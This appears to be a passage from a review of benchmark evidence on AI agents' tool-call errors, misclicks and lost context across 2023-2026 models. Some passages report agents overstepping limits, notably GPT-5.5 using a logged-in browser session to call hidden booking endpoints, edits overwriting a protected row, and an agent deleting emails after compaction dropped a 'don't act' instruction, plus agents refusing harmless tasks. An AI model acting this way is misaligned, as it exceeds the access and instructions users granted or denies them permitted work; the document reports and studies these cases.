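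The Claude models also made different errors. Of Claude 3.5's 44 errors, 38 were wrong arguments in a database update. Claude 3.7 made none of these, but it failed to call a tool properly eight times, which Claude 3.5 never did. The paper's label for this failure, "not initialized", covers both malformed calls and omissions, where the agent answers in ordinary prose without calling the tool. Huang and colleagues inspected 200 examples from three weak models and found that about 68% were omissions and about 32% were malformed calls. They give no such split for the GPT or Claude models, so some of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 may have come from fewer omitted calls.

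Size mattered far more than release date in this test. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generation, success rose from 13.9% with 3 billion parameters to 57.3% with 7 billion, 96.6% with 14 billion and 100% with 32 billion, then slipped to 95.1% with 72 billion. OpenAI's models show a similar effect. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the newer series, made 284 tool errors, about 20 times as many as the 14 made by the older but larger GPT-4o mini.

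The invoice tasks were easy enough that the best models made no errors. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tasks, with unfamiliar tools and long chains of steps. Each task is a text-based escape room in which the agent must work out how the tools depend on each other and pass the output of one to the next. The difficulty level is the number of linked tools and objects. At level 20, a solution needs at least 37 calls on average.

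The most common malformed call in the paper's breakdown leaves out a required argument. The table shows how often this happened at level 20, where each model attempted each of 60 puzzles once. Dividing that figure by the average number of calls gives a rough error rate per call.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Missing-argument errors per puzzle | Calls per puzzle | Errors per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
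| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 0.3 | 101 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.1 | 214 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 6.2 | 138 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 10.9 | 120 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 12% | 1.9 | 141 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 5% | 13.4 | 151 | 8.9 |

GPT-5.4 made 90% fewer missing-argument errors per puzzle than GPT-5, even though it made many more calls. GPT-5 made 8.7 such errors per puzzle at level 10, well below the hardest level. It was also the only one of the 11 models in this analysis to send calls with a broken overall structure, up to two per puzzle, while GPT-5.4 sent almost none. These figures make GPT-5's very high share of tool-use failures in SWE-Bench Pro less surprising, though the caps on turns and cost partly explain that share.

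By contrast, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved nearly three times as many level-20 puzzles as Kimi K2 but left arguments out of its tool calls three times as often. At level 15, it made fewer of these errors than K2, 0.2 per puzzle against 0.8. K2.5's level-20 average of 6.2 amounts to about 370 errors over single attempts at 60 puzzles, and a few runs that kept repeating the same faulty call could account for most of them.

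Some of the missing arguments may have been left out deliberately. After a failed call, the environment shows which of the agent's values were right, so an agent that is still missing some values could submit the ones it has to test them. Guo and colleagues count an incomplete call as an error whatever the reason, so the figures for GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 may include some of these tests. Testing does not explain GPT-5's structurally broken calls, which left out essentials such as the name of the tool.

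### Small models still fail at the mechanics

Developers often choose models with a few billion parameters for factory controllers and other local hardware. Wang and Woisetschläger (2026), in *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, tested such models, and some larger ones, from the Qwen (Alibaba), Phi (Microsoft) and Mistral families. The agents had 12 steps to find the cause of an unexpected cloud bill or a system fault. All the models used the same prompts and harness.

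For Qwen, about 90% of failures were wrong answers from runs that otherwise worked. For Phi, most failures involved a tool error, usually in a run that then reached the step limit. Wang and Woisetschläger say execution failures dominate for Mistral too, but in their breakdown, wrong answers make up 58% of Mistral's failures on billing tasks and 53% on system faults.

Multiplied by each family's failure rate, these shares give the approximate number of attempts in every 100 that failed with a tool error:

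| Family | Billing tasks | System faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 10 |
| Mistral | 25 | 45 |
| Phi | 35 | 67 |

The gap between model families is larger when expressed this way than as percentages of failures. Qwen's numbers are low, but it was still not a reliable agent. Its agents could operate the tools but usually reached the wrong conclusion, finding the cause of only 5.9% of the system faults.

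The study compares generations only by accuracy, and the results are erratic. Phi-3.5 scored close to zero, while the similarly sized Phi-4 Mini scored 28.6%. The study didn't adapt its prompts to each model, so some of the tool errors could come from a mismatch between the harness's format and the one a model had learned. AgentBench had found the same problem in much larger models three years earlier.

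### Syntax errors return in an unfamiliar language

Strong models now write Python and other common languages with few syntax errors, but they were trained on vast amounts of code in those languages. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models without that advantage, using Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. They translated 248 tasks from two standard Python benchmarks and asked for solutions in Cangjie. The algorithms should have been familiar to the models, so the main new difficulty was the language.

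Given only a description of each task, GPT-5 wrote Cangjie code that compiled 5.2% of the time. The rate rose to 58.1% when the prompt included a summary of the language's syntax, about 2,100 tokens long. When GPT-5 worked as an agent in Codex, where it could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise its work, the rate reached 80.6%.

Across the six models, about 84% of the failures without help came from syntax borrowed from another language. For example, the models wrote `if x > 0:` as in Python, but Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. The database agents of 2023 similarly reverted to the formats they were trained on. These errors are only partly slips, because a model cannot misapply a rule it never learned, and the large gain from a short summary suggests that missing knowledge was much of the problem.

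The remaining errors look more like slips, since GPT-5 could usually produce a valid solution from the information it had but did not do so every time. With the summary in the prompt, it solved 64% of the shorter tasks in a single draft, and 96% when it wrote ten separate drafts and only one had to be correct.

Counts of syntax errors can also hide other errors. Cheng and colleagues classified each failed program by the first problem they observed, so a program with bad syntax never reached the later checks. Their percentages, applied to all 1,488 attempts, mean that foreign syntax spoiled about 80% of programs without the summary and 19% with it. The share spoiled by calls to nonexistent library functions, or by misuse of real ones, rose from about 12% to 22%. This was probably because more programs got far enough for the compiler to find these errors, not because the summary caused them.

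An example in a familiar language could make GPT-5's code less likely to compile. When the researchers gave it a working Python solution along with the Cangjie summary, the share of its programs that compiled fell from 58.1% to 40.3%. In the agent loop, where GPT-5 could correct borrowed syntax after seeing the compiler's errors, the Python solution did not lower that share, and GPT-5 solved more tasks with it than without it.

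### How firm the decline is

Six of these comparisons put two successive models from one developer through the same test and count errors directly:

| Models | Test and measure | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | ToolScan, calls in the wrong format | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to May 2025 | Aider, problems with a faulty edit | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Invoices, tasks lost to tool errors | 1.2% | 0% |
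| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | Invoices, tasks lost to tool errors | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | AgentEscapeBench level 20, missing arguments per puzzle | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | AgentEscapeBench level 20, missing arguments per puzzle | 1.9 | 6.2 |

Errors fell in four pairs of models and rose in two. The models in each pair came out within about a year of each other, and the measures differ too much to link the pairs into one series from 2023 to 2026. The evidence therefore supports a decline reasonably well as a tendency among leading models, but its overall size is unknown. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, partly supports this view. It found substantial, credible progress in choosing the right tool for a single request, but much weaker performance when an agent has to track information over several turns or decide whether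 to call a tool at all.

Some recent models still make malformed tool calls. GPT-5 left out arguments far more often than Kimi K2, which came out a month earlier, and the edits with invented arguments that Ronacher found came from two recent Claude models. In K-Bench, models that became available within a few months of each other in 2026 had tool error rates between 3% and 26%. Small models have improved least consistently, and an unfamiliar format or language can cause these errors again even in a strong model.

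Long tasks also offset some of the gain. At level 20 of AgentEscapeBench, GPT-5.4 left out an argument in only about one call in 200, but it made more than 200 calls per puzzle, so it still averaged about one such error per puzzle.

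## Misclicks in agents that operate a screen

The clearest evidence on misclicks comes from tests that name a target and ask for a single click, because researchers can identify a misclick only if they know the intended target. Scores on these tests have risen steeply since early 2025. Agents that operate a screen still fail most long tasks, but misclicks no longer seem to be the main reason.

### How a screenshot becomes a click

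Given a screenshot, the agent returns coordinates such as (1000, 500), measured in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. "Grounding" is researchers' term for converting a description, such as "the Save button", into a point on the screen.

Some misclicks come from scaling screenshots. Suppose the harness shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 768 × 432 before the model sees it. A button at (1000, 500) now appears at (400, 200), so the model or the harness has to multiply both numbers by 2.5. If neither does, the click lands at (400, 200) on the real screen, far from the button. Even with the right conversion, an error of 4 pixels in the small screenshot becomes 10 on the real screen. *OSWorld* (2024), which introduced a widely used benchmark for desktop agents, tested this effect by shrinking the screenshots while still requiring coordinates for the full-size screen. OpenAI's GPT-4V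 completed fewer tasks as the screenshots got smaller.

Small targets leave less room for such errors. In the professional software screenshots collected for *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the average target fills 0.07% of the image. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that is a square about 38 pixels wide. One model of the time worked with images of 448 × 448 pixels, which would leave the same target about 12 pixels wide.

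Screenshots also go out of date. If the page changes while the model is responding, the click lands on whatever is now in that spot.

### Measuring aim separately from success

To build ScreenSpot-Pro, people with at least five years' experience of an application captured their screens as they worked, drew a box around a target and wrote an instruction for it. The model answers each of the 1,581 instructions with a point, which is correct if it falls inside the box.

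Click accuracy does not by itself determine whether an agent completes its task. An agent that misses a button may notice in the next screenshot and click again, while an agent with perfect aim will fail if it opens the wrong menu. ScreenSpot-Pro scores reflect both aim and knowledge of what icons mean, since more than a third of the targets are icons without a text label. The test uses still screenshots, so it cannot detect clicks that come too late.

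### The starting point in 2024

The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Agents that saw only screenshots completed at most 5.8% of them, and the best result with any kind of input was 12.24%. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%.

*OSWorld* found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failed attempts. The agents often wrote down detailed, accurate steps and then clicked in the wrong place. One miss tended to lead to others. Some agents kept clicking and adjusting until they reached the 15-step limit, and others opened an unrelated program or pop-up and could not get back.

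The 75% figure is the share of failures that contained a misclick, and misclicks may have caused far fewer. GPT-4 got the best result using a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions, without any screenshots. It still failed 88% of the tasks, which suggests that poor aim was not the only obstacle. Agents also knew too little about the software. When one had to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor, it tried menus at random until it ran out of steps.

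### Grounding and success rates since 2025

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen about fivefold since its launch:

| Reported | Model | Could it zoom in? | Correct clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | No | 18.9% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B, guided by GPT-4o | Yes | 48.1% |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight (7 billion parameters) | Yes | 52.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 76.9% |
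| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No | 87.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No | 92.7% |

The first two rows show how much of the early difficulty came from the size of the targets. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest where the target was likely to be, then gave OS-Atlas only that part of the screenshot. OS-Atlas's score rose from 18.9% to 48.1% without further training. GPT-4o's knowledge of software probably helped too, since it could infer that a "new" button is usually near a "delete" button. The small model in *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) learned to narrow its own focus in a similar way.

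The September 2026 scores come from OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*. None of the three models used tools. The share of missed targets fell from 81% in the first row to 7%, which is still high for a long task. An agent with a 92.7% chance of hitting each target would hit 30 in a row only about 10% of the time (0.927^30). Most buttons are larger than these targets, though, and an agent can usually try again.

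Success rates on OSWorld rose over the same period. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a revised version of the benchmark. According to gentic.news, the revision in July 2025 fixed more than 300 task bugs, so scores from 2024 are not strictly comparable. These are the results for several Claude models, by the number of steps allowed:

| Model | Date of result | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
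|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | – | – | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | – | – | 86.0% |

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus completed 2.4% of the original tasks from screenshots with a 15-step limit. Higher step limits explain part of the later gains, but scores also rose when the limit stayed the same. Better planning and more knowledge of software would also raise scores, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from more accurate clicking.

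### What goes wrong in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. After inspecting trajectories from all the models, the researchers concluded that agents could generally click and write code well enough, and described five other recurring problems.

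Agents acted on outdated or incomplete information. In one task, the agent fills in a purchase-order form while a manager keeps posting messages that change the rules. A late message raises the hardware budget limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once will follow the old ones. In a visa application task, the applicant's proof of funds was $6,000 short, and weaker agents submitted the form without asking the user for the missing evidence.

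Some agents responded too slowly to keep up with a changing screen. Others lacked specialist knowledge. One took 202 steps to turn an engineering drawing of a bracket into a 3D model that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

Agents also skipped verification. In an expense claim that took nearly 500 steps, the agent submitted the report with attachment images missing and an error in the location for a daily allowance. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's activity. In long runs, agents lost details they had gathered earlier and drifted from the task.

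This analysis is qualitative and does not include a misclick rate. The closest figure is for the label "GUI/visual grounding issue", which covers wrong coordinates and any misreading of the screen, such as overlooking which item is selected. It applied to 22 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, 50 of Claude Opus 4.7's, 57 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 66 of MiniMax M3's. Visual errors therefore remain common, but even more runs, 84% to 95%, ended with a result that missed the exact requirements. A run could have more than one label. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, including for its own runs, and people then checked them. Some spatial failures also remain. In one puzzle, GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to drag pieces into place and could not finish the level.

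On live websites, an accurate click can still fail because of how the agent moves the mouse. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on real sites, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs. Anti-bot systems frequently blocked the agents, whose typing and mouse movements did not look human. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but it scored 33.3%, less than half its score on OSWorld-Verified. Some agents also failed because they refused harmless tasks or stopped before the last step.

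### A click that arrives too late

One OSWorld 2.0 task shows how an agent can aim correctly and still miss. The user asks for the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, on a copy of a travel-booking site. A pop-up advertising a discount drifts continuously across the search results, and the agent has to close it to reach the hotel. In the failed attempt that XLANG Lab illustrates, this happens:

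1. The agent takes a screenshot, which shows the pop-up in the upper right, and works out the coordinates of its Close button.
2. While the model is responding, the pop-up moves.
3. The harness clicks at the coordinates, but the button is no longer there.
4. The next screenshot shows the pop-up at the lower left, still open. The agent works out new coordinates and misses again.

The point was on the Close button in the screenshot the model received, so ScreenSpot-Pro would have counted the click as correct. Suppose the button is 40 pixels wide and the pop-up moves sideways at 100 pixels per second. A click aimed at the exact centre will miss if it arrives more than a fifth of a second after the screenshot. A faster response or a prediction of the movement would help, but better aim would not. Like the clean-up command run on a live database, this error is closer to a mistake of judgement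 than a slip, because the agent acted on outdated information about the screen.

XLANG Lab calls this a structural limit of agents that work from separate screenshots, and says no amount of extra reasoning can overcome it. That seems too strong, because Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. But Opus 4.7 completed only two of the benchmark's six such tasks, in which the screen changes continuously, and Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 completed none.

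Newer models may do better simply because they are faster. In simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their partial scores were 72.6% and 65.7%, but these cover only the tasks that work offline, so they are not comparable with Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Total time does not measure how long each screenshot was out of date when the agent clicked.

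### Replacing clicks with direct manipulation

GPT-5.5 received full marks on the hotel task after bypassing the interface. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and unresponsive buttons, it typed JavaScript into the browser's address bar to read the site's code, where it found the internal requests behind the booking pages. It used the browser's logged-in session to send the request that opens the checkout, then reached the final page through an address it had written itself, with the room and price filled in.

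This was typical of how GPT-5.5 worked. It mainly manipulated code, files or page structure directly in 77 of 108 runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7. It made substantial use of the visible interface in only 29 runs, compared with 87 for Opus 4.7. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.5 had the fewest visual errors, so its low error count is weak evidence that it clicks accurately. In a separate count of unsafe behaviour, however, Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface more often than GPT-5.5 (45 runs compared with 27), mostly because it made more changes to the system environment.

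Changing a file directly, rather than clicking through an application, can suit the user well. A single command may trim a video more quickly and precisely than a series of clicks. But direct changes can also introduce errors. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. In a presentation task, it delivered rendered images although the user needed editable objects.

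Users may also care how an agent completes a task. In the original OSWorld, an agent told to use GIMP to cut a section from a video used the command-line program ffmpeg instead. In the hotel task, the user got the requested checkout page, but XLANG Lab argues that the agent crossed a boundary by using the logged-in session to call hidden parts of the site. Whether such a workaround is a purposeful deviation depends on what the agent understood the user to want.

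The case is clearer when the harness explicitly lets agents act without using the screen. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) adds tools to the OSWorld tasks and tests whether agents choose well between calling a tool and using the screen. Yutori marks which leaderboard entries could act through code. The highest score, 90.2%, is from an agent with that option, and the best score without it is Claude Fable 5's 86.0%.

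## Lost context and repeated actions in long runs

On the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, agents that could click accurately still lost details they had gathered earlier. Researchers use "lost context" to describe any of three faults: the harness drops a fact because the history no longer fits in the context window, the model overlooks a fact that is still in its prompt, or the agent repeats an action even though its prompt shows that the action failed. Leading models now seem to repeat failed actions much less often. They still lose requirements from earlier in a session, and longer tasks give them more chances to lose them.

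### When the history outgrows the window

When a session nears the limit of the context window, many harnesses have a model summarise the history and then continue from the summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Codex, Claude Code and several other harnesses do this. The model writes the summary before anyone knows which details later steps will need. The next compaction starts from that summary, so it can drop more details but cannot recover those already lost.

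In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects an agent's adherence to a user's instruction. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

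Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) whose summary had dropped the instruction and in 2 of the 25 (8%) whose summary had kept it. The sessions came from 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the follow-up message, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Many of these histories were unrelated conversations stitched together, which could make a single instruction look irrelevant. But the summaries did little better on real coding tasks, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints in the original request. In one set of tool-use histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew, while the summaries stayed roughly the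 same length.

The harness causes much of this loss. When Wang and colleagues extracted the constraints separately and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains the model to choose when to compact, so that it can do so at the end of a stage of work rather than when the context window fills up.

### Facts that stay in the prompt without being used

In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction was still in its context, in the user's latest message.

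As a prompt grows, it gets harder for a model to pick out the relevant passage. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) notes that the same model behaves better with a short context than with a long one, and therefore recommends frequent compaction. Compaction makes the remaining facts easier to use but may leave out one that the agent needs.

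In an ordinary agent task, it is hard to tell whether a late failure came from a long prompt or a bad plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) avoided this problem by supplying the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Each turn was scored on whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Suppose that "apple" is 12, "river" is −40 and "stone" is 7, which makes the correct totals 12, −28 and −21. A model that answers −27 on the second turn has failed the task as a whole, but if it then answers −20, it gets credit for the third turn because it added 7 correctly.

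Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result under the compounding formula. Larger models lasted much longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

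### How earlier errors cause later ones

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

If the history contains no errors, any decline in accuracy must come from the length of the run. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect with an error-free history. But their accuracy dropped as the share of planted errors rose, and greater size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of errors makes further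 errors likely.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards models for correct results instead of likely text, or because the models no longer see their reasoning from previous turns and so work out each answer afresh. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers did not reliably solve the problem.

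Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. Among the models that used it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents doing real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, but they counted some inefficient plans and misjudged progress, which can have other causes. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* notes that the fitted failure rate of AI agents falls as a task goes on, which is evidence against self-conditioning. It could still be happening, though, because the runs most likely to fail may fail early, leaving the easier ones to continue.

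Unlike mistakes in the adding task, an agent's errors can change files and databases. Hiding past mistakes helped models with the running total, but it can harm an agent. A summary that leaves out a mistake can also leave out the need to fix it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points where one had stored a wrong value in a planning task, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When a note identified the error and gave the correct value, the new agents got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead edited the history to show the correct value as already stored, the agents got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. Most runs used up their 24 steps, so some of these differences may reflect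 how quickly the agents worked.

### Why an agent repeats a call that has just failed

After a failed call, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the prompt. The error message should discourage the model from repeating the call, but the model can now copy the call's text from the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured these two effects in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible actions, their probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

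Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. A warning not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more common, because it returned the model to the same prompt that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Copying was weaker in larger models, but even the largest one tested was far smaller than those used in leading agents.

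Some repetition is sensible, such as checking every minute whether a download has finished. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a loop only if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result as before. Agents sometimes complete a task despite pointless repeats. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as a repeat once the agent has already tried it at least twice in the same situation. It found such repeats in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks, and the agent still completed 14 of those 44.

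### GPT-4 and o1 in METR's failed runs

The best-known evidence that agents have stopped repeating failed actions comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, randomly sampled failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They read the runs and gave each one a single label:

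| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The drop in repetition is very unlikely to be due to chance. If repetition were equally common in both agents' failures, a gap this wide would appear in about one pair of samples in 400, by Fisher's exact test. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the true share of o1's failures that involve repetition could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. The evidence for a rise in early abandonment is weaker, because a gap that size would appear by chance in about one pair in 14.

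Because o1 solved more tasks, the ones it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues say this may explain why it abandoned tasks more often, though that behavior could also be a quirk of o1. Harder tasks probably do not explain the drop in repetition, because they give an agent more chances to get stuck.

The difference in harnesses is a bigger problem for the comparison. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, and its harness ran each one. o1's harness had it propose six commands, score each twice and run the one with the highest score, which gave it a chance to reject a repeat. But Kwa and colleagues say that recovery from mistakes improved from GPT-4o onwards, and GPT-4o used the same harness as GPT-4. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used that harness, and after failing several times to patch a file, it successfully rewrote the whole file. These examples suggest that the model accounts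 for part of the improvement, but Kwa and colleagues give no counts for them.

Some of the change may also come from how a stuck agent ends its run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, often just before it gave up. If each run gets only one label, an agent that repeats itself a few times and then submits a poor answer could be given either label. o1 was not the only model to stop early. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let agents decide when to stop looking for hidden rules. In one environment, Qwen3-235B then made about 25 tool calls instead of 99 and scored 6 points lower.

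### Forgotten requirements in coding sessions

In most coding benchmarks, the agent receives every requirement at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converted 75 such tasks into conversations. A language model played a busy developer who opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and then revealed further requirements one at a time. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% of the original tasks but only 24.7% of the conversational versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 50.7% to 26.7%. Both agents took more than three times as many steps on the conversational versions.

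GPT-5.5 then reviewed 287 failed runs by all five models in the study. "Forgotten requirement" and "technical implementation bug" each made up about a third of the labels it assigned. Because a run could have several labels, the share of runs with a forgotten requirement could be higher than a third. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned, so the agent was not at fault for missing them.

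In one example, the user wanted a message-queue library to notify a consumer whenever it lost its active role. The user later asked for a way to promote a different consumer by hand. The agent added this feature, but it did not notify the consumer being replaced. Raghavendra and colleagues do not say whether the harness had compacted the history by then, so we can't tell from the label whether the agent lost the earlier requirement to context overflow or still had it and failed to see that it applied to the new feature.

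The number of messages explains only part of the drop in success. With a more forthcoming simulated user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 needed about half as many exchanges, but each still solved only 29.3% of the tasks. By the end, the strongest models had addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average, but passing the tests usually requires addressing nearly all of them, so one forgotten detail can make a model fail a task.

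### Repetition in weaker models

Agents still repeat steps in 2026. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 100 command-line tasks. Repeating steps, disobeying the task's specification and checking the work poorly were among the most frequent problems in all three models' failed runs, though each was less frequent in GLM-5.2's.

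GLM-5.2 also failed only about 27% of its attempts, compared with 45% for Tmax-9B and 58% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the gap in repetitive failures per 100 attempts is even wider. The comparison shows that stronger models repeat themselves less, but it doesn't show that each new generation does, because all three models date from the same period. The judge compared actions by meaning, so "step repetition" includes repeats that an exact-match count would miss.

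GLM-5.2 can still get stuck repeating the same action. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a trial at the company Funnel in which the model repeated a database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the tool showed only the first 20 rows of each result, and the model kept repeating the query to get the rest. Every call succeeded, so counting tool errors would not have revealed the problem. Some of the agent's saved instructions also referred to tables that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.8 worked around most of these problems.

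### What gets worse as tasks get longer

The evidence of decline is strongest for repeated failed actions. METR's samples suggest a decline, as does the finding that reasoning protects a model from its own earlier errors. No study has yet applied METR's labels to the leading models of 2026, so the current rate is unknown.

Models have also become better at using long prompts. Increasing model size alone nearly eliminated the effect of run length over 100 turns of simple addition. Coding sessions are much more demanding because an earlier requirement may not matter again until the user asks for something new. Some of the strongest models available in mid-2026 still forgot requirements in SWE-INTERACT, so the problem persists even if it has become less common.

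No comparison of context overflow across model generations exists, and its effect depends mainly on the length of the task and the design of the harness. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 9.7% of real coding sessions had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. The share of sessions with a compaction was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude, which fits Codex's shorter context window. A larger window postpones compaction, but users who give agents longer tasks will fill the extra space. If the summary made during compaction drops an instruction, even a model that follows instructions perfectly can't know about it unless the user repeats it or the harness has stored it elsewhere.

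## How much of the decline belongs to the model

The count of malformed calls can fall even when the model itself has not improved. The provider may have blocked invalid text while the model was writing it, the harness may have repaired bad calls before logging them, or an engineer may have fixed a fault in the software that runs the model.

Repairs by the harness can hide a rise in a model's error rate. Suppose an older model gets 2% of its calls wrong and its harness rejects all of them, so the logged error rate is 2%. A newer model gets 4% wrong, but its harness repairs nine in ten of these without logging them, so the logged rate is 0.4%. The logged rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, although the newer model makes twice as many errors.

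### Blocking invalid text as the model writes it

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one token. The schema is part of the prompt, but by default nothing in this process enforces it. Bölük (2026), in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, describes the schema as documentation, which the provider may or may not check.

Constrained decoding, which providers often call strict mode, adds a step before each token is drawn. Software works out which tokens could continue the text towards a valid call and masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero. It then divides each remaining probability by the sum of those remaining, so that they add up to one.

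Take the earlier edit that changes `TIMEOUT = 30` to `TIMEOUT = 60`. Assume that the schema requires `path` and then `edits`, that each edit must contain `oldText` and then `newText`, and that no other arguments are allowed. Leaving spaces aside, the mask changes like this as the model writes the call:

| Text just written | Allowed next | Examples of masked text |
|---|---|---|
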